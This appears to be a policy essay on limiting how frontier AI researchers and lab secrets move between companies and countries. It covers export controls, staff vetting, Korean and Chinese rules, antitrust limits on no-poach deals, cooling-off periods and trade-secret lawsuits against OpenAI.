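American rules restrict access to technology. Under the deemed-export rule in the Export Administration Regulations, a lab that would need a licence to send a file to Beijing also needs one to show the file to a Chinese colleague in San Francisco. Chipmakers, defence contractors and universities have worked under this rule for decades, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) notes. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons under the regulations, so the rule covers only some foreign-born people at American labs.

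The rule applies only to technology that the government controls, and the government had never controlled an AI model in this way before June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a licence to release two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls of its kind. The order was close to an earlier proposal to license foreign employees' access to frontier models, but it covered only one company and came without warning.

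Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it argued that other public models could do the same things without a bypass. It could not sort users by nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers, and its foreign employees also lost access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official's confirmation that the Commerce Department sent the letter. Just Security reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation.

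The order did not limit where anyone could work. Anthropic's foreign researchers kept their jobs and could still use its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, so little research was probably lost in the 18 days. The order covered only two models, both Anthropic's, so under a longer ban a British or Indian researcher there could have regained access to a frontier model by moving to OpenAI. This might have encouraged the domestic moves that a cooling-off period is meant to delay. A longer ban would also have slowed Anthropic relative to other American labs, whether or not it was more careful than they were.

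The letter was a response to feared misuse of a model, so it is a poor test of a policy on staff. But Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had also discussed barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models altogether, and dropped the idea from an executive order that June after the industry objected.

In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against labs that do not co-operate with the government (The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*). A lab that depends on foreign researchers would still have good reason to fear an order like the one in June. The export rule that the Commerce Department issued on 19 November covers chips and remote access to computing power, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), and does not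 deal with staff. A presidential task force on AI has 120 days to report on risks including security at the labs, but the topics listed in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* do not include staff vetting.

The arrest of an OpenAI engineer has added to the pressure. In early October the FBI charged Abdulrahman Alfozan with hiding an audio recorder behind a television in a company conference room. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that the advocacy group Humans First responded by calling the presence of foreign nationals at AI companies a security threat. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go, but he did not say a foreign state was behind it (Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*).

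Alfozan is a Saudi citizen, but the deemed-export rule would not have applied to him because he is a permanent resident of the United States. A non-compete would not have helped either, because the charge concerns what he did while he still worked at OpenAI. If the allegations are true, the case supports better internal security but offers little evidence about where researchers should be allowed to work next.

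### Vetting in place of exclusion

Just Security proposes that labs screen foreign staff according to what each person can access. Companies in other controlled industries already write technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled material and on what conditions. Most companies log who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information on request, so an AI lab's plan would have to include logging staff prompts and the model's responses.

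For most employees, reviewers would only check immigration status and search government lists. They would look more closely at the foreign contacts of anyone who uses unreleased models or tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. They would ask whether she travels regularly to a country of concern, has business ties there or stays in touch with its officials. American arms-export rules already use a similar test, under which nationality alone does not bar someone from access. The few people able to copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would get something close to a security clearance, with continuing checks. Aschenbrenner wanted clearances for everyone with access to the key secrets.

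California law makes deeper background checks difficult. If a lab hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate, it must explain the inquiry to her, get her written consent and let her request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the person being assessed.

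The federal government could do the checking itself. In a memorandum issued a week before the letter to Anthropic, the president told defence and intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". An agency could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. That would solve the lab's legal problem, but the researcher could lose access to her work without learning why, and a mistake about her would be hard to correct.

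Chinese nationals are the hardest case. The export exceptions for citizens of some partner countries do not cover them, so a lab would need an individual licence before letting a Chinese researcher see controlled technology. The policy is to refuse licences for military technology. Just Security therefore expects labs to exclude some staff from tests that try to elicit weapons-related answers from a model.

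Those tests are safety work. A Chinese researcher could keep making the model more capable while the lab barred her from checking whether it can help someone build a weapon. A policy meant to slow capabilities and protect safety research would do nearly the opposite.

Licensing might also slow some moves between American labs. A licence goes to the employer that applied for it, so a Chinese researcher who changed labs would presumably have to wait for the new lab to get its own before she could start controlled work. The wait would work like a cooling-off period, although its length would depend on how quickly officials processed the application. An American researcher with the same knowledge could start immediately.

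### South Korea's designated specialists

South Korean law has a more formal process for deciding whom a state control should cover. The *Act on Special Measures* (2022) for high-tech strategic industries lets the industry minister designate a "strategic technology" based on its effect on supply chains, national security, exports or jobs. A committee of up to 20 people, chaired by the prime minister, must approve each designation. It also decides on the designation of "specialized personnel" in these technologies.

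The Act then requires a company to get the minister's approval before it sells or transfers a strategic technology to a foreign firm, or enters certain mergers with one. Designating a technology as strategic does not by itself stop an engineer from changing jobs. Any limit on where she works next would have to come from the Act's protective measures (Article 14), an older law on industrial technology, or her contract.

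Korea's procedure is the useful part of its system for anyone designing restrictions on frontier researchers. Korean law defines what is protected, and a named body is responsible for the decisions. Chinese officials reportedly add people to the travel list without publishing criteria.

The Korean procedure would suit AI less well than industries that change slowly. Two committees must consider each technology before the minister can designate it, and a new training method may give a lab an advantage for only a few months. A broad designation such as "large language models" would avoid the delay but would cover thousands of people who know no secrets.

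The Korean system is also aimed mainly at foreign rivals. A strategic technology automatically becomes a "national core technology" under the older law. That law defines such a technology by the harm that could follow "if divulged abroad", in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That definition gives the government little reason to stop an engineer from joining a competitor in the same city.

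### Which moves the controls affect

A researcher on China's travel list can apparently still move between Chinese companies, and the American rules do not restrict citizens or permanent residents. None of these controls would have stopped Noam Shazeer from leaving Google for OpenAI. Slowing moves between labs in the same country would require a different law.

China's travel approvals restrict moves abroad more than any garden leave does. In the delay model, they cut the rate at which foreign labs can hire listed researchers to almost zero while officials refuse permission. They also limit conversations at foreign conferences, which a non-compete does not. Researchers can still make video calls, though Song and Guan's advice suggests that engineers should be careful about what they say on them.

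But China has less to protect, because its best models trail the American ones by several months. Its labs may still have methods worth learning, especially for training good models with fewer chips, but a researcher who moved from Hangzhou to San Francisco would probably teach her new employer less than one who moved the other way.

The United States has the larger lead but no comparable control on researchers leaving. The deemed-export rule limits what a foreign employee can learn while she works at an American lab, but it does not stop her or an American colleague from later taking a job in China. Taking controlled technology with her would be an illegal export, but most of what she knows about training models may not be controlled, and no one can easily tell which parts she uses.

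### What the controls may cost

Nobody has yet measured the harm these policies do, and most of the available evidence is prediction. Bloomberg's reports suggest that Chinese engineers with global ambitions may leave earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important. Evidence from Michigan gives this some support, since more inventors left the state after non-competes became enforceable. Emigrating from China is much harder than leaving Michigan, so the response in China may be smaller.

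Engineers who left China at the start of their careers would take far less secret knowledge with them than those who left later, but China would lose more of their research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of every hundred engineers would emigrate halfway through their careers if there were no controls. China would lose the equivalent of five full careers. If controls stopped all ten but caused more than five others to leave at the very start, China would lose more research than it would have without controls. A fairly small response from young engineers could therefore cancel the research benefit of the controls.

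People who want to slow AI worldwide would gain little from this exchange. A young engineer who leaves China may well join an American lab, where she will have more chips to work with. Just Security cites a Global AI Talent Tracker figure that 72 per cent of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions. If that is right, China's exit controls came too late to keep most of them.

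Recruitment may suffer in both countries. In China, travel limits apply to important people, so someone who is promoted or founds a successful start-up could now lose her freedom to travel, and so could her family. In the United States, about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad, according to CSET figures reported by Just Security. That group includes naturalised citizens and Americans with foreign degrees, so a ban on foreign staff would affect a smaller share. Labs do not publish their own figures.

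A broad American exclusion could also spread knowledge faster. A foreign researcher who loses access to a frontier lab's new models after three years there can no longer do her job properly, but she still knows the methods behind the older models and is free to leave. A lab in London, Paris or Beijing could offer her a job without restrictions. Just Security argues that such policies would push talent towards foreign competitors, and China already has programmes to recruit it. Graded vetting carries less of this risk, since most staff would keep their access.

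Some of the lost research would be on safety. Joint projects and visits let researchers pass on practical skills that papers convey badly, as Felstead argued about co-operation between labs. A Chinese safety researcher on the travel list would need official permission to spend a month with an American team. Even if she got it, the team might have to keep her away from its unreleased models, which most need testing.

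## Designing a narrow restraint, and the alternatives to one

A restraint on moves between American labs could come from one lab acting alone, from several labs acting together, or from the federal government.

California law leaves a lab acting alone the least room to restrict job moves. Merely putting a non-compete in a contract is a civil violation there, according to *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5* on Public.Law. So a lab there can't rely on a non-compete it never means to enforce, even though such a clause kept many recruiters from moving in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment.

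The lab could instead offer to pay a departing researcher for each month she doesn't work for a rival. A court might well treat a promise not to join one as a void restraint, but without that promise, a rival could outbid the lab.

The lab that hires her has more freedom, because it decides what she works on. In 2017, according to Mondaq, Uber took the engineer Anthony Levandowski off its work on lidar, the laser sensors in self-driving cars, shortly before a judge ordered it to. AI labs could likewise keep new hires away from model training for a few months. But this would hurt the hiring lab and help its competitor, so the lab would probably do it only when it feared a lawsuit.

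### Why labs cannot simply agree

If every lab accepted the same delay, none would lose out to the others. They could promise not to hire one another's researchers, or to hire them only after a six-month gap. Either promise would be a form of no-poach agreement and would expose the labs to antitrust liability.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and dividing up a market, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. Labs compete for the same researchers, so a promise not to recruit each other's staff looks much like dividing up a market.

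The closest discussion of safety motives concerns a co-ordinated pause in AI development. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a pause as a per se illegal agreement to limit output. Even under the rule of reason, the labs might not be able to defend the pause on safety grounds. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided that competition was better.

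Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different because its worst risks fall on people outside any deal. But a lab's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and damages of triple the loss. State attorneys general could also sue, even if federal officials chose not to.

A no-poach agreement would probably be harder to defend than a pause. A judge could believe that labs agreed to a pause for safety, since it costs them sales. A no-poach agreement instead saves them money by depriving researchers of the rival offers that push up their pay, which would also give those researchers an obvious reason to sue.

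The antitrust risk depends on the form of the agreement. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed several versions of a pause that begins when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead considers the risk small if each lab decides independently to pause, because the labs have not agreed on anything. The risk is greatest with a formal agreement and somewhere in between when each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor.

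For hiring, the middle version might have an auditor tell each lab when a new hire may start training models. To work, it would still need commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, and these would help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement.

Congress could reduce the danger. An existing law on joint research guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects and limits damages to actual loss. The law excludes agreements that restrict output, but Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions tied to a specific safety risk. He also proposes an exemption for sharing safety information, modelled on one for cybersecurity. That would help labs exchange safety methods directly, which might make hiring less important for spreading them.

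Labs could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they adopted it. A favourable answer would reassure them that the department was unlikely to challenge the plan, but it would not stop researchers from suing.

### A federal law or a licence condition

Felstead considers a federal statute the cleanest solution for a pause, since companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. The same reasoning applies to a compulsory cooling-off period. Congress would have to state that the new law overrides California's. It would probably also have to name the agency in charge and define its powers, because the FTC's national rule on non-competes failed for lack of authority. Felstead sees no sign that a law requiring pauses is imminent. A law on job moves would face the same obstacles in Congress, as well as opposition from the researchers.

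A government could also attach the restraint to a licence that labs would need to train the largest models. The licence could forbid a lab to put a newcomer on frontier training until six months after she last had access to another licensed lab's secret methods. An agency would then inspect a handful of companies instead of pursuing individual researchers. The rule could also cover contractors and people who arrive when a lab buys their company.

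The United States has no general licence of this kind. The export licence that the Commerce Department demanded of Anthropic in June concerned foreign users and staff, so a similar order could not delay an American who moved from Google to OpenAI. A training licence would also not cover labs abroad or start-ups too small to need one.

### The choices and what each costs

It makes more sense to base a restraint on what people could see than on their employer or job title. The rule would cover anyone whose account could open unreleased training methods in the past six months, and most disputes could be settled by checking the lab's access logs. A rule for everyone at a lab would be easy to apply, but it would hold back thousands of people who know nothing a rival needs. A rule based on job titles would miss engineers with ordinary titles and wide access.

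A lab could abuse an access rule because it controls who has access. A manager who wanted to keep a good engineer could share one secret document with her and so bind her for six months. Requiring full pay during the wait would discourage this, since each extra person covered could cost the lab half a year's salary.

"Full pay" needs a definition, because much of a researcher's income may come from shares. If she received only her salary and her shares stopped vesting, she would bear most of the cost herself. If the government paid, the lab would have no reason to keep the list of restricted researchers short. If the lab paid everything, the expense would strain a young company's finances more than Google's.

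When the waiting period begins matters more than how long it lasts. If a six-month period began when a researcher resigned, she could keep learning secrets until that day and would then sit at home. If it began when she lost access to secrets, she could spend the six months on other work at the same lab and then leave at once. The rival would get equally old knowledge either way, although colleagues at the lab might still tell her things over lunch. A full year would cost twice as much in pay, and in the delay model the second six months added less than half as much delay as the first.

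Exemptions work better if they depend on a researcher's next job rather than her last one. A researcher who joins a university, a regulator or an outside evaluator is not going to train a frontier model, so she could start immediately. The rule would have to treat paid consulting for a lab as working there. Otherwise a rival lab could fund her university post and pay her to consult four days a week.

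Safety work at a rival lab is harder to exempt, because some safety methods also make models more capable. One possible rule would let a newcomer evaluate the rival's models from her first day but bar her from training them until the six months were over. Someone like Andrea Vallone could then share what she had learned about distressed users. A specialist in training on human feedback would have to wait, even if she wanted to use it only to make models safer. Evaluators would also still talk to the people who train the models.

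Whistleblowers need protection from their old lab, but if they were automatically exempt, anyone could skip the wait by filing a complaint before resigning. A regulator could release only people whose reports met a legal test, though deciding that might take longer than the six-month wait. It would be simpler to require the lab to put the researcher's pay for the whole wait into an outside account at the start, so that it couldn't stop paying someone who criticised it. The rule should also leave researchers free to speak throughout.

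A body outside the labs would have to rule on exceptions, because two labs could otherwise waive the wait for each other's staff. The people best able to judge whether a method is still secret have usually worked at a lab and may want to work at one again, which could bias their rulings. The body would also need a deadline, because a researcher entitled to an exemption would lose half its value if a decision took three months. Releasing applicants automatically after two weeks without a decision would prevent that, but some would be released by mistake.

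### Six months for people who know the training methods

Suppose Congress adopted a six-month paid cooling-off period for anyone with access to a frontier lab's unreleased training methods, starting the day they lost that access. The figures below are invented to show the scale.

Suppose a lab has 2,000 technical staff, 300 of whom can see the methods. If 15 per cent of the 300 leave each year, that is 45 people, of whom perhaps 15 want to join another frontier lab. Paying those 15 for six months each, at $1 million a year, would cost the lab $7.5 million annually, which is small for a company that spends billions on chips. Seven or eight former researchers would be waiting at any time. The annual cost could rise to $22.5 million if the lab had to pay all 45, and some would have a reason to get a rival's offer just to qualify for the pay.

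In the delay model's middle case, six months' leave delays a rival by 2.1 months. This assumes the leave binds everyone who could take the method to the rival, but there are several ways to avoid it. If one in five of these people avoided it, the delay would fall to 1.6 months, and if half did, it would fall to 0.9 months.

*Early departure.* Congress would debate the law for months before it took effect, which would give anyone thinking of changing labs a reason to move at once and rivals a reason to make offers. The bill could therefore set off a rush of job moves that spread the secrets it was meant to protect. Congress could apply the rule to moves made after the bill was introduced, but that would penalise people for doing something lawful at the time.

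Once the law was in force, a researcher could also decline access to a secret project because she expected to leave soon. The rule would still serve its purpose, since she would have less to take with her, but the lab would have fewer people for its most sensitive work. Those who accepted might be the people least interested in leaving, whether or not they were the best researchers.

Any restraint under state law is weaker because researchers can move to California to escape it. A federal rule would prevent that. California's ban on non-competes also covers those signed elsewhere, although Fisher Phillips' *One Year of California's New Non-Compete Law* notes that after a year no California appeals court had ruled on how far the ban reaches.

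Researchers could still leave for foreign labs. The rule could cover the foreign offices of American labs, so that a researcher could not avoid it by moving to OpenAI's London office, but it would not cover a lab based in Paris or Beijing. A researcher who had to wait six months to join Anthropic might be able to start at a foreign lab within a week. Export controls restrict the technology she may take with her, but they do not bar her from taking the job. If the main concern is China, a rule that delayed only domestic moves could make things worse.

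A rule about starting a new job may not apply when a lab buys the company where a researcher already works, because she keeps the same employer under a new owner. The Waymo case shows how a researcher could use this gap by founding a start-up that a rival then buys. Levandowski left Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, in January 2016 and founded Otto, a self-driving truck company. Uber bought Otto that August for $680 million and put him in charge of its own self-driving programme.

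He joined the rival about seven months after he left, so a six-month wait would already have ended. He could also have spent those months developing what he knew, unless the rule barred him from founding a company in the field. But that bar would also stop researchers who distrust every existing lab from founding a company to try a different approach.

The licence condition described above would handle purchases of labs better, because it would depend on what each person had seen and when. A lab that bought a competitor would have to keep the competitor's researchers off its own training runs for six months. That would be awkward for two labs that wanted to merge to stop racing, and such mergers usually reduce the danger in Armstrong's race model. An exception for mergers would help these labs, but a lab that wanted only a competitor's staff could use it too.

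### What trade-secret law can reach

Several measures slow the spread of secrets without restricting where anyone works next, and labs can already use them in California. The table compares them with the six-month rule.

| Measure | Copied files | Know-how in someone's head | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDA | Forbids sharing them | Forbids revealing secrets, but breaches are hard to detect | Broad terms can discourage criticism |
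| Trade-secret lawsuit | Strong if the owner can prove copying | Weak | Can frighten people who have taken nothing |
| Fewer people with access | Fewer people can copy them | Fewer people learn it | Slower research and less internal scrutiny |
| Pay for staying | No direct effect | Keeps it at the old lab until she leaves | Rivals can match it, and it favours rich labs |
| Six-month cooling-off period | No direct effect | Delays it | Lost work, and a new federal law |

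A company can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act if a departing employee takes its secrets. It must show that someone improperly acquired, disclosed or used the secret. If it succeeds, a judge can order the person to stop, but under *18 U.S.C. § 1836. Civil proceedings*, the order cannot "prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship". Any condition on the person's employment must rest on "evidence of threatened misappropriation and not merely on the information the person knows". An order also cannot conflict with state laws that protect the right to practise a lawful profession, according to National Law Review, so a company cannot use the federal act to avoid California's ban.

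The order in the Waymo case shows that a narrow restraint is still possible. The judge barred Levandowski from lidar work at Uber but let him keep his job there. Waymo's logs had recorded him downloading more than 14,000 files shortly before he left. Without those downloads, Waymo could have pointed only to what he knew, which is not enough under the act.

Some other states accept a broader argument called inevitable disclosure, which lets a court assume that someone who takes a very similar job will use her old employer's secrets. California rejects this argument because it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete, as Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains. So a Californian lab cannot sue a former researcher merely because she remembers what she learned there.

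### xAI's case against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI after eight xAI engineers and executives had moved there. xAI alleged that one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, had uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account. A judge temporarily barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he had deleted its information, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. The order was close to the kind that the federal act forbids, but it was based on alleged copying and would have ended once xAI confirmed the deletion.

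That order made it harder for xAI to win its case against OpenAI. Beck Reed Riden observes that because Li never started work, xAI had no basis for claiming that OpenAI had used anything he took. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the case. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had pointed to eight people leaving around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI.

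xAI's second version focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and in the training that follows a model's main run, and wanted to learn how xAI had built Grok 4. Judge Lin replied that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, The Star's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. She dismissed the case on 15 June without leave to amend it.

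According to Mondaq, she gave two reasons. Li had allegedly shown a slide marked "confidential", but OpenAI's staff could have thought the word referred to the recruitment process, so xAI had not shown that they knew they were hearing its secrets. And even if Li did reveal secrets, OpenAI only received them passively, which did not count as acquiring them because a company must actively seek a secret to acquire it.

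A candidate who volunteers his old lab's methods in an interview may therefore be liable, but the lab interviewing him is not liable just for hearing them. It would be liable if it knowingly used them, but the old lab would need evidence of that. The ruling thus leaves open job interviews, one of the easiest ways for algorithmic secrets to spread.

The case may not be over. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reported in July that xAI had appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* (Konnath, 2026) reports that on 30 September a judge refused to make xAI pay $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees because xAI's claims, though they failed, were not "objectively specious".

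If the case had gone further, xAI would have had to prove that its secrets had influenced OpenAI's models. Beck Reed Riden doubts that outsiders could prove this, because even the developers can't fully explain how their models work. In an earlier dispute over self-driving cars, the company WeRide relied on timing. A rival had shown advanced driving abilities ten weeks after an employee left WeRide, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently so fast. The judge accepted this as evidence of copying. Frontier labs improve their models so often that a sudden gain would be much weaker evidence.

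### Apple's case against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees who now work there on 10 July 2026. The case concerns consumer hardware, not the training of AI models, and Apple can point to kinds of objects and files that xAI could not. It alleges that Chang Liu, an engineer, used a bug to reach Apple's network after leaving the company and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. It also alleges that Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, asked job candidates to bring "actual parts" to their interviews. If these claims are true, people at OpenAI went looking for secrets. Judge Lin found this missing from xAI's case.

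Apple asked the court to prohibit the use or disclosure of its secrets and to order the return of its material, but it did not ask the court to bar either man from working at OpenAI. Its request fits both the federal limit and California law, and it leaves the roughly 400 other former Apple employees at OpenAI free to keep working there.

Apple has since got much of what it wanted. At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction, and OpenAI promised not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reports that the judge can enforce the promise and OpenAI must make forensic copies of devices belonging to 14 employees. Apple describes the promise as an order, though OpenAI made it voluntarily.

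On 27 November OpenAI countersued, accusing Apple of stealing its secrets through an employee who went back to Apple. Apple says it found no evidence of this. Larson reports in *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions* that OpenAI also attacks a clause that stops former Apple staff from recruiting their old colleagues for a year, and a confidentiality agreement that covers almost everything non-public an employee learns. Three days later Apple asked to expand its own case. Mekelburg reports in *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role* that Apple now alleges OpenAI stole at least 481 trade secrets. OpenAI denies stealing anything and has asked the judge to dismiss the case.

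OpenAI's complaint about the confidentiality agreement matters for any lab hoping to use a strict NDA in place of a non-compete. If an NDA covers all non-public information, including general know-how, a researcher can hardly do the same job elsewhere without risking a breach. In an earlier case against Apple, a California court held that employers may not use trade-secret law to stop people from using their own knowledge in a new job, because that would amount to an after-the-fact non-compete. A similar principle could limit how much an NDA may cover.

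A lawsuit can also discourage moves that no court would forbid. Days after suing, Apple wrote to about 40 of its former employees at OpenAI, demanding that they keep their documents and meet its lawyers, according to a Financial Times report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). An engineer still at Apple might hear about those letters and decide not to leave. Lawyers told Schliep (2026) that AI companies increasingly use such lawsuits against competitors and former staff. If the suits deter people, they act as an unofficial restraint without a time limit, pay for those who are deterred, or an exemption for safety work.

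Trade-secret law also has a different aim from a policy to slow AI. According to National Law Review, a court may in some cases let the defendant keep using a secret in return for a reasonable royalty. The royalty compensates the owner, but the capability has still spread.

### Telling fewer people

A lab can also limit what its own staff learn. Apple says it gives projects code names, splits its files into separate stores, allows access only to those who need it, and records who opens what. Such controls reduce what any one person can take to a rival, and also protect against spies and gossip. If the lab has to sue, the access records can become its best evidence, as Waymo's did.

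These controls work only if companies apply them consistently. OpenAI argues that Apple encouraged staff to keep work files in personal cloud accounts and failed to cut off one departing engineer's access, Mondaq reports. Apple says the engineer exploited a bug. Research labs that have grown quickly and rely on open discussion would probably have more gaps than Apple, which is famous for secrecy.

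Giving fewer people access to a method could slow its spread about as much as a short period of leave. If half as many people knew the method and hires therefore carried it to rivals half as often, a rival's average wait would rise by 1.3 months in the delay model's middle case, compared with 2.1 months from six months' leave for everybody. A lab could restrict access at once, without a law and without keeping anyone from working.

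When a lab limits who can see its results, researchers repeat each other's failed experiments and miss chances to combine ideas. Safety staff may also lose sight of what the lab is building. If only the forty people training a new model know how it works, no one else can raise informed objections, and most of those forty have a stake in the model's success. A lab could give its safety team access to every project, but those researchers would then know more secrets than almost anyone else, and a rule that restricts job moves based on access would always apply to them when they left.

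### Paying people to stay

Labs can also make leaving expensive, usually by granting shares that a researcher earns over several years and loses if she leaves early. In 2025 California voided most terms of a related kind, called "stay-or-pay", under which an employee who leaves must pay her employer. Promising a researcher more money for each further year she stays should still be lawful, since she owes nothing if she leaves.

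If a researcher would lose $2 million in shares by leaving, a rival that badly wants her can offer $2 million for joining, and the largest companies can do this for dozens of people. Shares that are lost on leaving therefore deter moves to small labs more than moves to Google or Meta, and they are least effective at retaining the few researchers whose knowledge is worth the most.

It also applies wherever she goes. She stands to lose the same $2 million if she leaves for a university, a regulator or an outside evaluator, none of which is likely to replace it. A well-drafted cooling-off period would not restrict those moves.
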